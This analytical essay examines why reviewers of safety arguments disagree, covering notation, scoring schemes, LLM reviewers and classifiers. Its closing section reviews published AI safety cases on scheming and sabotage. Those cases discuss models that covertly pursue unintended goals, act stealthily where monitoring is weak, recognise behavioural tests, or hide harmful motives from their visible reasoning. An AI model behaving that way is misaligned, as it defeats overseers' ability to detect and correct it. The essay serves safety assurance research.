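The shapes and arrows in GSN have fixed meanings that a reader has to learn. A small diamond under a goal, for example, means the author has not yet developed the argument for it. A reader who takes the diamond for decoration may think the goal needs no further support, while a trained reader will report a gap. Local habits can add to the confusion. In the ASPEN project, people wrote objections in the rounded boxes that GSN normally uses for context. They labelled these boxes as rebuttals, but without the label a reviewer trained elsewhere would probably have read the objections as background.

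Reviewers who misread different parts of a diagram will disagree even if they have the same knowledge and standards. If two reviewers each judge 70% of the links correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 58% of the links. But a confusing notation could also lead both reviewers to make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making their judgments more accurate.

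People who use GSN tend to say that it is easy to read. Participants in the ASPEN project had a lecture of about an hour on the notation, and Kuramitsu reports that none of them had difficulty reading the diagrams. Four of the nine practitioners whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed also found graphical cases easy to understand. But as a group, the nine rated the difficulty of navigating and understanding large cases, especially graphical ones, as their most important problem. Five said it was important to combine diagrams with text and tables. One safety analyst uses GSN "in small amounts" to show the overall argument and puts the rest in prose.

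That mixture could produce disagreement, because a reviewer who works mainly from the diagram and one who works mainly from the text have partly reviewed different documents. Greenwell's reviewers, for example, read only the GSN version of the RVSM argument, and readers of the accompanying prose might have found fewer gaps or different ones.

#### What the experiments measured

Diagrams did less well in controlled experiments on related subjects. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* compares tables and diagrams as ways to show how attackers might harm a system. In two studies, 69 and 83 students answered questions about these models. The researchers scored precision (the share of a reader's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the reader gives). Tables worked better for simple questions and, in some cases, for complex ones.

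One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the tasks favoured tables. In response, the researchers ran a further experiment with 61 professionals, averaging nine years' experience, to test whether text labels and a terser style of drawing would make diagrams easier to understand. The concern is relevant to GSN because its boxes already contain written claims, so a weakness of diagrams with little text may not apply.

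*text vs graphs in argument analysis* is closer to the task of reviewing an argument, although its arguments were political debates. Twenty participants analysed them with a text editor and with an editor that draws graphs. The researchers found trade-offs between the two, and neither editor was better overall. They also noted that there had been little evidence that graphs were better than ordinary text.

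Comprehension scores also don't measure whether readers agree. Suppose a question has ten correct answers, and one reader lists the first eight while another lists the last eight. Both have perfect precision and 80% recall, but they share only six of the ten answers, so their any-two agreement is 60%. If they had listed the same eight, their precision and recall would be unchanged, but their agreement would be 100%.

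No one seems to have measured, in a controlled experiment, how closely reviewers agree when the same safety argument is presented in GSN, CAE, a table or prose. Nor does anyone seem to have varied the reviewers' training in GSN, which would be necessary to separate the effects of an awkward notation from those of an unfamiliar one.

Even a perfect notation would not remove all disagreement. A table of the pump case would list the top claim, the two sub-claims and the two test reports, but it would omit gravity, just as the diagram does. So if notation is an important cause of disagreement, switching to prose or training the reviewers should mostly remove disagreements about what the author has claimed and how the claims are connected, but have much less effect on disagreements about what the author forgot.

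### Effort, order of reading and purpose

Reviewers with equal skill and identical standards can list different defects if they don't read the same pages. Suppose two reviewers of a 500-page case each have time for half of it and find every defect on the pages they read. If they choose their pages at random, about a third of the defects they find between them will be on both lists. If both start at page one and stop in the middle, their lists will be identical, but both will miss every defect in the second half. High agreement can therefore result from a shared reading order and deadline. A study of reviewers should at least record how long each of them spent and which parts they read.

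The order of the documents may also affect a reviewer who reads all of them. The experts interviewed in Nair's study often formed an overall opinion early, and psychologists know that people revise first impressions too slowly. A reviewer who starts the pump case with a clean test report may read the later incident reports more charitably than one who starts with the incidents. This is easy to test by giving reviewers the same documents in random orders, but nobody seems to have published such a test with safety arguments.

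Reviewers can also have different ideas of what the review is for. One may want to list every flaw, while another wants only enough to justify sending the case back. One of Greenwell's reviewers stopped flagging a repeated mistake while the other flagged it every time, probably because they had slightly different aims. A reviewer who thinks the case is a draft will also accept gaps that would be alarming in a final submission.

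The ASPEN classroom is a clearer example, though it concerns people using the case after approval. When the server failed, the operator asked the instructor to keep the students from all logging in at once. The instructor asked for more servers instead, because the case claimed that the service could add them. The operator seems to have treated the claim as a description of the design, while the instructor treated it as a promise. Kuramitsu had also told participants to report "risks" instead of "rebuttals", to make objecting easier. The paper has no comparison group, so we don't know whether this worked, but the wording of instructions could plausibly affect how many objections a reviewer reports.

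### Two reasons to reject one claim

The second-level claim in the pump case that the software keeps the motor at or below the prescribed speed shows how these causes could be told apart. Its evidence is the report of 4,000 simulated infusions without a failure. Reviewer C is a software tester and Reviewer D is an intensive care nurse, and both reject the claim:

- C wants 99% confidence that the software overspeeds less than once in 1,000 infusions, and 4,000 tests are not enough for that.
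- D notices that in every test, somebody typed in the rate in millilitres per hour. On D's ward, nurses often enter a dose for the patient's weight and let the software work out the rate. Nobody has tested that calculation.

The two reviewers reach the same verdict but list no defects in common, which doesn't explain why their lists differ. A researcher should therefore show each reviewer the other's objections and ask whether each one is true and whether it is serious enough to reject the claim.

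If D replies that 4,000 tests are plenty, C's objection comes from a stricter standard. The researcher can measure the difference by offering both of them reports with 2,000, 3,500 and 5,000 tests. Someone who wants 95% confidence would accept the second and third, while C would accept only the third. C may say they didn't know nurses entered doses by weight, and add D's objection to their own list. That difference comes from background, so another intensive care nurse would probably raise the same point and another software tester probably wouldn't.

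Other causes would leave different traces:

| Cause | What one would expect to see | What should reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit standards | Both reviewers know the facts, but only one thinks the gap matters, and the same person is strict in other cases | A stated threshold |
| Background | Each reviewer accepts the other's points on seeing them, and colleagues in the same profession find similar defects | Sharing findings |
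| Notation | Reviewers give different answers to factual questions about what the argument claims | Training, or the same argument in prose |
| Effort | The shorter list has nothing from the parts that its author skimmed | More time, or an agreed set of pages |
| Order of reading | Reviewers who started with the same document reach similar verdicts | A fixed order, though this may only give everyone the same bias |
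| Assumed purpose | Reviewers describe the decision they are helping to make differently | Clear instructions |
| Inconsistency within each reviewer | A reviewer's own second reading differs about as much as another person's reading | Averaging several readings |

The traces overlap in places. A reviewer who skimmed a page will accept a colleague's point about it, just as someone without the relevant knowledge would. The researcher could distinguish skimming from missing knowledge by asking the reviewer to reread the page before seeing the colleague's notes. A tired expert should then find the defect, but C would still miss the one D found.

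### Which causes have good evidence

In the strict sense, nobody has demonstrated any of the main proposed causes. That would take an experiment in which someone changed one of them, such as the threshold or the notation, and measured whether reviewers of the same safety argument then agreed more. There seems to be no such experiment for standards, background, notation, reading order or assumed purpose. The evidence that exists has different strengths:

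| Cause | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit standards | Reported by practitioners | Interviews with experts, and detailed work on one nuclear assessor's reasoning |
| Domain knowledge and role | Reported by practitioners | One project with a developer, an operator and users, plus interviews |
| Training in logic | Conjecture | One pair of reviewers |
| Notation | Demonstrated for understanding security risk models, but conjecture for disagreement about safety arguments | Experiments with students |
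| Effort | Conjecture | Guidance that asks assessors to look harder at larger risks |
| Order of reading | Conjecture | General psychology |
| Assumed purpose | Conjecture | One incident, and a difference in how two reviewers counted a repeated mistake |

There is fairly good evidence that assessors use unwritten standards, since several research teams found this when they questioned experts closely. The evidence that these standards differ enough between assessors to change verdicts is much weaker. Two assessors who cannot explain their thresholds could still have the same one, perhaps because they trained in the same office.

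The best-supported explanations for disagreement are simple oversight and inconsistency. Inspectors of software requirements miss many of the faults in a document, and students who rate the same small argument twice often give different answers. Neither result comes from professional reviewers of a full safety case, but both effects are hard to avoid and would cause disagreement even between otherwise identical reviewers. Researchers should therefore estimate how much disagreement these effects would produce alone before attributing a difference to a reviewer's standards or profession.

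The likely cause also depends on whether one compares reviewers' lists of defects or their confidence in the argument. Oversight seems to account for most of the difference between the lists of Greenwell's two reviewers. Differences in confidence may have another cause, since reviewers with the same information can still want different amounts of proof. My best guess is that background and oversight explain most differences between lists of defects, and that unwritten standards explain more of the differences in confidence, but the published studies are too small to settle this.

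## Whether scoring schemes and automated reviewers reduce disagreement

If reviewers differ because each applies an unwritten standard, one remedy is to ask them all the same detailed questions and combine their answers with a formula. This kind of scoring scheme replaces one large judgement, such as whether a hazard log is good enough, with many small ones. Graydon and Holloway report that the developers of the EviCA tool expected it to make assessment "more systematic and consistent". A more radical remedy is to automate the review, since a machine does not tire when it reads the same argument again.

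### Scoring one piece of evidence

EviCA (Evidence Confidence Assessor) is a prototype that Nair and colleagues built to score the evidence in a safety case. It divides confidence in a piece of evidence into trustworthiness, meaning freedom from flaws, and appropriateness, meaning how well the evidence supports the claim. Trustworthiness is divided further into factors such as the people who produced the evidence, their methods and their tools. The factors have equal weights unless the assessor changes the weights.

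At the lowest level, the assessor answers questions from a checklist. For a hazard log, one question is whether someone other than its author verified it. The assessor picks one of five grades from "definitely not" to "absolutely" and states how certain they are. Answering "yes" with 80% certainty puts 80% of the belief on "yes" and leaves 20% unassigned. Unassigned belief means that the assessor doesn't know, which is different from choosing the answer "maybe".

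EviCA combines the answers using evidential reasoning, a method related to Dempster-Shafer theory. In the developers' example, an assessor answers two questions about the team's independence and two about its competence. The beliefs combine as follows, with nothing on the two lowest grades:

| | Medium | High | Very high | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 9.1% |
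| Competence | 23.1% | 46.2% | 0% | 30.8% |
| Trustworthiness | 9.9% | 45.2% | 28.1% | 16.8% |

A question-by-question table has a clear advantage over a bare "sufficient" because two assessors who reach different results can use it to find the question they answered differently.

The final step, which turns the bottom row into words, is less convincing. Nair and colleagues take the middle value of the five percentages, 9.9%, and report "medium" confidence because that value belongs to the medium grade. But 73% of the belief is on "high" or "very high", and the ordinary median of the distribution is "high". They also treat 9.9% as the assessor's confidence in the assessment itself and call it "very low", although the assessor left only 17% of the belief unassigned. Someone who reads only the summary could therefore get quite a different impression of the hazard log from someone who reads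 the table.

The scheme also probably would not bring a strict assessor and a lenient one closer together. If the second assessor graded every answer one step lower with the same certainty, the whole bottom row would move down by one grade. Random errors, by contrast, partly cancel. If an assessor's errors on 16 equally weighted questions are independent and typically one grade in size, the error in a simple average is about a quarter of a grade. Scoring should therefore help more with each reviewer's inconsistency than with stable differences in standards between reviewers.

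Factual questions might also reduce differences in standards, because they leave less room for taste. But reviewers can agree on the facts and still misjudge the evidence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two safety engineers with a long history of incompetence, one of whom writes a hazard log that the other verifies. They work independently, their manager has recorded this, and they have attended the right workshops. One of EviCA's questions is whether there is information on the competence of the staff. There is, even though it shows that they are incompetent, so any number of assessors could truthfully answer "absolutely" to every question and end up with very high confidence in the log.

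### How small differences reach the top claim

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for working out confidence across a whole argument. Reviewers first check the logic and deal with the defeaters. Then they estimate the probability that each bottom-level claim is true, and the method carries these estimates up the argument one step at a time.

The rule for each step depends on how the sub-claims support their parent. Bloomfield and Rushby draw all the ways in which the parent claim could be false as an area, and ask how much of that area each sub-claim removes:

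- If the sub-claims deal with separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards, confidence in the parent is their weighted average.
- If they cover the same ground in independent ways, the doubts multiply. For example, testing might give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis (automatic examination of the code) might give 90%. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%.
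- If each sub-claim depends on the success of the one before, the confidences multiply.

The method then multiplies the result by the reviewer's confidence in the step's side-claim. If the reviewer is 90% confident that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough, the 99.5% result falls to just under 90%.

As an invented example, let a confident reviewer give 95% to each of three sub-claims and a cautious one give 90%. Leaving the side-claim aside, they would reach these figures for the parent claim:

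| How the sub-claims support the parent | Confident reviewer | Cautious reviewer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown (doubts add) | 85.0% | 70.0% | 15.0 |
| All needed, in sequence (confidences multiply) | 85.7% | 72.9% | 12.8 |
| Each covers an equal part (average) | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| Each covers the whole independently (doubts multiply) | 99.99% | 99.90% | 0.09 |

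The same five-point difference can triple or almost vanish. In the last row, though, the cautious reviewer's doubt is still eight times the other's (0.1% against 0.0125%), which matters if being wrong could be catastrophic. The gap can also return if the reviewers differ on the side-claim that the three lines of support are independent. If the confident reviewer is 99% sure of it and the cautious one is 90% sure, their final figures are about 99% and 90%, and most of their disagreement comes from that one judgement.

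When every component of an argument has to hold, small differences in reviewers' confidence in each component have a larger effect on the overall result in longer arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated that a fragment with seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. A reviewer who gave each component 98% would reach 87%.

Reviewers may also choose different rules for combining confidence in sub-claims. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, three sub-claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the result ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on the rule. In the pump case, one reviewer might treat the software limit and the cut-off as independent protections against excessive speed, while another suspects that both rely on the same faulty sensor. With 90% confidence in each protection, the first reviewer would calculate 99%.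 The second might assume that the protections fail together, which leaves confidence at 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the side-claim state and justify the relationship between the sub-claims, and that reviewers who aren't sure of it try several rules to see whether the choice matters, which would at least make the dispute visible.

The method doesn't settle disagreements between reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby call the estimates subjective judgements that reviewers should preferably reach through consensus, so reviewers have to do much of the agreeing before they calculate anything. Assessors may also apply an extra adjustment factor at any step, and they can disagree about that too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the result mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. It may still be useful for this when two reviewers' totals differ, because they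 may agree about which sub-claim is weakest.

### When a formula hides the disagreement

One of the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway examined came from Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, who used Bayesian belief networks. Its example concludes that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, confidence in safety comes to 89.5%. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

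| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

They call it implausible that anyone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would still be 86% confident in the system. The example also shows that agreement between reviewers can be a misleading test of a formula. A reviewer who is sure the hazard list is complete and one who is sure it isn't would report confidence within four points of each other, because the formula gives almost no weight to the point on which they disagree.

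Another of their counterexamples has the opposite fault. It applies a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues to an argument about 21 hazards, in which the evidence for one hazard strongly suggests that the developers have not eliminated it. The method still scores the safety claim at 0.765 for sufficiency, high enough to accept, because the good evidence for the other hazards outweighs the bad. When Graydon and Holloway describe 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, sufficiency falls to 0.079 and the argument fails. Two analysts with the same knowledge of the same system could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they divided the hazards differently.

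Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method doesn't have these faults. They would treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side-claim and multiply by confidence in it, so the two extreme reviewers would get 89.9% and 0.09%. The second reviewer wouldn't get as far as the calculation, because nobody could accept the argument as logically sound while believing that the list is incomplete. Bad evidence about one hazard would be a defeater, which reviewers would have to resolve before calculating anything.

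Requiring reviewers to accept each claim as "true" before calculating a score handles the extreme cases well, but the result then depends heavily on what they accept. Suppose an argument has 20 equally weighted sub-claims, with 95% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the last. A reviewer who accepts the weak one as true calculates an average of 93%, while a reviewer who doesn't accept it gets no figure and sends the case back. They reach different verdicts because they disagree about whether to accept one sub-claim, which the formula doesn't determine.

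Bloomfield and Rushby are less persuasive on how analysts divide the claims. If two equally weighted sub-claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten sub-claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole, so assessors would lower their estimates. They may be right, but an experiment could easily check this prediction about how people behave. Keeping the ten sub-claims' combined weight at half the total would also solve the problem, as long as the reviewers agreed on the weights.

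### Fewer grades instead of finer ones

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which reviewers mark each bottom-level claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. A reviewer can mark a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, or if somebody can control the claim well enough to treat it as an assumption. Otherwise the claim is uncertain. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the conclusion of that step is also uncertain.

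One example is a machine learning tool that looks for cracks in images. In tests, it finds about as many cracks as human experts find in the same images. But experts might find more when they inspect the structure itself. Nobody has resolved that doubt, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection is uncertain.

One scoring scheme counts knowledge as strong only if, among other conditions, the interpretation of the evidence is uncontroversial. Two reviewers who seriously disagree about what a test means should therefore both mark the claim uncertain. The scheme is unusual in treating disagreement as information about the claim instead of trying to average it out.

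The drawback is that one uncertain claim usually makes the top claim uncertain. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims to be true, and each of two reviewers has a 97% chance of marking each one true, independently of everything else. They will agree on about 94% of the individual claims. But each has only a 54% chance of marking all 20 true, so they will agree on the top claim only about half the time. Real reviewers would probably do better than this, because they would often doubt the same weak claims. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

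### What the schemes' developers tested

Nair and colleagues evaluated EviCA by surveying 21 safety experts using the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way of asking whether people find a tool useful and easy to use. Most of the experts expected EviCA to make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that people in such surveys sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. Even if every expert was sincere, the survey measured what they expected after a presentation. The experts didn't separately score the same hazard log, so there were no scores to compare.

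In the only other experiment on any of the 12 methods, students used the Visual Assessment of Arguments, and the experiment compared their answers with their own earlier answers and with a formula. Bloomfield and Rushby support their newer method with calculations and worked examples. No published test seems to have had several reviewers assess the same safety argument with and without one of these schemes, so we don't know whether scoring reduces disagreement between reviewers, increases it or has no effect.

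The work scoring requires is easier to estimate. Graydon and Holloway count at least 51 elements in the confidence argument that EviCA attaches to each item of evidence. An air traffic control case that cites nearly 400 documents would need more than 20,000 elements. The software draws the diagrams, but a person still has to answer the questions, and reviewers are unlikely to answer consistently when they are tired.

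Formal logic is another way to make an argument explicit, and the evidence for it is no better. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that propose writing all or part of an assurance argument in symbols or as strict deductions. Few made explicit claims about the benefit, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. One paper aimed to make arguments clear and convincing by translating them into temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time. It offered no evidence that readers found the result clear, although it noted that the argument ultimately had to convince a certification authority rather than a logician.

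Graydon accepts that formal checks can find some kinds of mistake, but worries that fewer people will be able to read the argument. If only two specialists can follow the symbols, they may agree very well, while the engineer who knows about open clamps on hospital pumps can't understand the argument well enough to object.

Graydon also observes that making an argument deductive only moves its uncertainty into a premise, such as "all hazards have been identified". Reviewers can then see where they disagree, but they may disagree just as much.

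### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models can review assurance cases written in GSN. They collected review criteria from the literature and wrote formal rules covering each one, the problems a reviewer might find and possible fixes. They then gave prompts based on these rules to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), along with assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

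Yu and colleagues scored the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and weaknesses by topic. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help the author. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are useful assistants but that human reviewers still need to refine their reviews. All four models are now well behind the best available, so these results may understate what a current model can do.

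These scores measure how good a written review is, not whether two models list the same defects or whether one model lists the same defects when run twice. A set of fixed rules might well make the reviews more alike, since every model looks for the same kinds of problem, but it could also make every model miss the same defects if the rules leave something out. To tell the difference, researchers could plant known defects in the arguments, including some that no rule covers, and count how many each model finds.

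### A classifier trained on agreement

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make ratings more objective by training a program on cases where people agreed. The training sets contained 32 cruise control defeaters and 42 collider defeaters, and the two reviewers had given nearly all of them the same ratings for what the flaw was and why it mattered. A language model called BERT turned each text into a list of 768 numbers, and simpler programs learned to predict the rating from those numbers and the defeater's place in the argument.

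Rohlinger and colleagues then tested the classifiers on the remaining defeaters, most of which the reviewers had disagreed about. The most balanced classifier had an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. But when the researchers compared the same classifier with one reviewer at a time, its scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

The combined score is higher than either individual score, probably because a prediction counted as correct if it matched either reviewer, which makes the test very easy. For the ratings of why a cruise control flaw matters, the published totals and kappa imply that the reviewers disagreed on 31 of 42 defeaters. In each case one said "generic" and the other "specific", so either answer would match one of them. A program that ignored the text and always answered "specific" would match at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42.

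The classifier behaved rather like that program. The table compares its agreement with each reviewer, measured by Cohen's kappa, with the reviewers' agreement with each other:

| Rating | Two reviewers | Classifier and first reviewer | Classifier and second reviewer | "Specific" ratings by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, what | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 36 of 42 |
| Cruise control, why | −0.50 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 40 of 42 |
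| Collider, what | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 47 of 50 |
| Collider, why | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 46 of 50 |

Rohlinger and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 40% and conclude that the classifier reduces subjectivity. But the reviewers' kappas were low by selection, and a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly zero with anyone, because chance predicts all of their agreement. The classifier's kappa is close to zero in three of the four rows. The first row is more encouraging, since the classifier agreed with both reviewers noticeably better than chance.

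A more general problem with learning from agreement is that agreed ratings are less reliable when reviewers make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each judge 80% of objections correctly and their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. They are therefore right in 94% of the cases where they agree, and those ratings would be good training material. But if the reviewers have the same training and make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. A classifier trained on their ratings would learn to repeat their mistakes consistently.

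Even when mistakes are independent, training only on cases where reviewers agree leaves out the disputed cases, which are 32% of the total in this example. The disputed cases are likely to be harder, and they are where a reviewer would most want help.

### Fifty copies of one model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* estimated probabilities for its cyber attack case using a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini instead of experts. The researchers did this because they worried that outsiders wouldn't trust figures that depended on which experts were asked.

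Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. It gave a probability, received a summary of all the answers and then gave a new estimate. The panel stopped once the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times on eight defeaters. One defeater, that developers have a financial reason not to shut down a dangerous system, averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. The standard deviations for all eight were between 4 and 7 points, which the researchers take as evidence that the method is reproducible.

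That is fairly good repeatability, but it is equivalent to one reviewer giving consistent answers, rather than several reviewers agreeing. All ten runs used one model, and giving copies of it different job titles doesn't give them different knowledge. If the model overestimates a risk by 15 points, averaging more copies won't correct the error. Repeating the exercise with models from other companies and with the defeaters reworded would be a better test of reproducibility.

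The copies don't seem to have been independent of one another either. If 50 independent estimates had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average should vary by only about $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$ points from run to run. A variation of 5 points would require a standard deviation of about 35. The unequal weights might explain part of the difference, but the copies probably also influenced one another's estimates, making them converge on a figure that was higher in some runs than in others.

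Seven of the eight estimates are also suspiciously close together, between 62% and 73%, although they concern matters as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators. The eighth, for the doubt that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning, was 19%. The other seven may really be about equally likely, but a model that tends to rate any reasonable-sounding worry as probable would produce the same pattern every time.

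The researchers tested the panel on 100 events from the forecasting site Metaculus that happened, or failed to happen, after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance came closer to happening 70% of the time. This is evidence in the method's favour, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If 40% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 40% for every event is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them.

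In the same test, the panel's answers were more often wrong when the copies' estimates differed more. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), but if the pattern is real, a wide spread of estimates is a useful warning of error. A procedure that repeats the question until the copies agree, and gives most weight to copies whose answers stay the same, may remove some of that spread before anyone sees it.

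## What published reviews of AI safety arguments show

AI developers have started to publish arguments that their models pose little risk, and specialists have published reviews of several of these arguments. Unlike the students who rated very short arguments for Cyra and Górski, these reviewers had relevant experience and worked through a whole case. Nobody designed the reviews to measure disagreement, so it takes some work to find where the reviewers differed and why.

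### Six readers of one DeepMind case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm this way. One branch of the argument is that, to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation. The other branch, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

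The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, but some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped create. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

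A week after studying the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts and whether the case seemed complete. They agreed it was incomplete, but some noticed much more than others. Barrett and colleagues report a clear correlation between how much a reviewer noticed at this stage and their experience with AI, evaluations and safety assurance. They give no figures, and with six people a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is still one of the few observations of specialists reading the same safety argument separately, and it fits the view that a reviewer's background affects what they notice.

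Taken together, the first readings already contained many of the points that the team later worked out in detail. The combined list could have been nearly complete even if the individual lists were very different. If each of six readers independently notices 35% of the defects, as one team of software inspectors did, their combined list will contain $1 - 0.65^6$, or about 92%, of the defects, but any two lists will share only about a fifth of their findings. Barrett and colleagues summarise the six lists instead of printing them, so we can't calculate any-two agreement for the 15 pairs.

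The early and late findings were also bound to overlap somewhat, because in the process the team recommends, the leader uses the first notes to decide who investigates what.

At the end, the team checked its first notes for anything it had not followed up and found four significant doubts:

- The case considers what the model can do, but not what it is inclined to do.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
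- Stealth may not be necessary where monitoring is weak.
- The text seems to switch between arguing that the model is incapable and arguing that human oversight would contain it.

These points are not minor, and the last concerns what kind of argument the case is. Barrett and colleagues say they might have developed them with more time. Another team with the same first notes and the same four person-months could have pursued these doubts, dropped others, and published a quite different review.

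### What DeepMind and the reviewers disagreed about

DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected the argument to hold into the near future. Barrett and colleagues judged the argument as support for a deployment decision and found important gaps. Both could be right, because the reviewers concluded that the argument did not show the model was safe, without concluding that it was dangerous.

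The main differences were these:

| Subject | DeepMind | Reviewers | What the difference is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model lacks the necessary abilities | Moderate support for this on the tasks tested, weak support for it in deployment | How far the tests carry over to real use |
| People under ordinary oversight | They cannot cause severe harm | The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 suggests they can | A fact, and the meaning of "severe harm" |
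| Doubts DeepMind itself listed | Important, but the case still holds | Not acceptable without an assessment of the remaining risk | The standard |
| The system and who will use it | Described briefly | Too vague to support deployment | The standard |

The reviewers' two examples in the second row were accidents, while DeepMind was mostly discussing employees who deliberately sabotage their company, so this may not be the plain dispute about facts that it looks like. In one example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In the other, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty software.

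The dispute also depends on what counts as severe harm, which the safety case doesn't define. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, and used losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that. An earlier DeepMind paper described severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity, and perhaps neither example would qualify. Bloomfield and Rushby would expect an undefined term to cause this sort of disagreement, and a one-sentence definition from DeepMind might have settled much of it.

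The choice of standard probably matters more. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The model's published documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. When the reviewers separately considered why DeepMind might have published the case, they collected 14 possible purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard and heading off regulation. These were possibilities rather than 14 different opinions, but they show how little the reviewers could learn from the document about what they were supposed to judge.

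Barrett and colleagues chose the deployment standard and set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the original authors' bias towards their own conclusion. The lack of a structured hazard analysis or a stated level of acceptable risk is a serious defect by that standard, though it would be unremarkable in a research paper. They praise the case as unusually explicit and attribute the gaps to the current state of the field. A journal referee could have accepted nearly all their factual points and still recommended publication.

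Two members of the team also weighed DeepMind's test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This method can produce a number, but the main text gives only verbal grades such as "moderate" and "weak". Barrett and colleagues considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers found the exercise useful for thinking about the evidence, but did not find its results useful. The team didn't assess confidence in the top claim because the argument still had unresolved defeaters. Their review therefore provides defects and a verdict, but no figure to compare with the probabilities from the 12 experts who judged a safety function.

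### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might on its own take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and published two reviews with it. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the external one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

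Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and both reviews endorsed that level of risk. In a talk called *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author compared their objections:

| | Internal team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the risk | Agrees | Agrees |
| Criticism in common | Doubts about parts of the argument and evidence | Doubts about parts of the argument and evidence |
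| Where it differed from the authors | Some of the report's framings | Some of its details |
| Position | Anthropic staff with the same information as the authors | Nonprofit with an unredacted report and answers to its questions |

METR classed three of its objections as significant, meaning that they create real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion:

- Anthropic was too confident that the model's written reasoning would reveal a harmful motive.
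- It relied too much on behavioural tests that the model might recognise as tests.
- It did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of the harmful actions in some scenarios.

METR also raised nine minor objections. It labelled only two of the 12 objections as problems of missing information and the other ten as problems of reasoning. At least two of those ten mainly ask Anthropic to state something more clearly, such as which evidence the conclusion depends on most. That leaves up to eight cases in which METR understood the argument, had seen confidential evidence and still drew a different inference. These cases are stronger evidence than most of the experiments for Strigini's view that some disagreement remains even when the argument is explicit.

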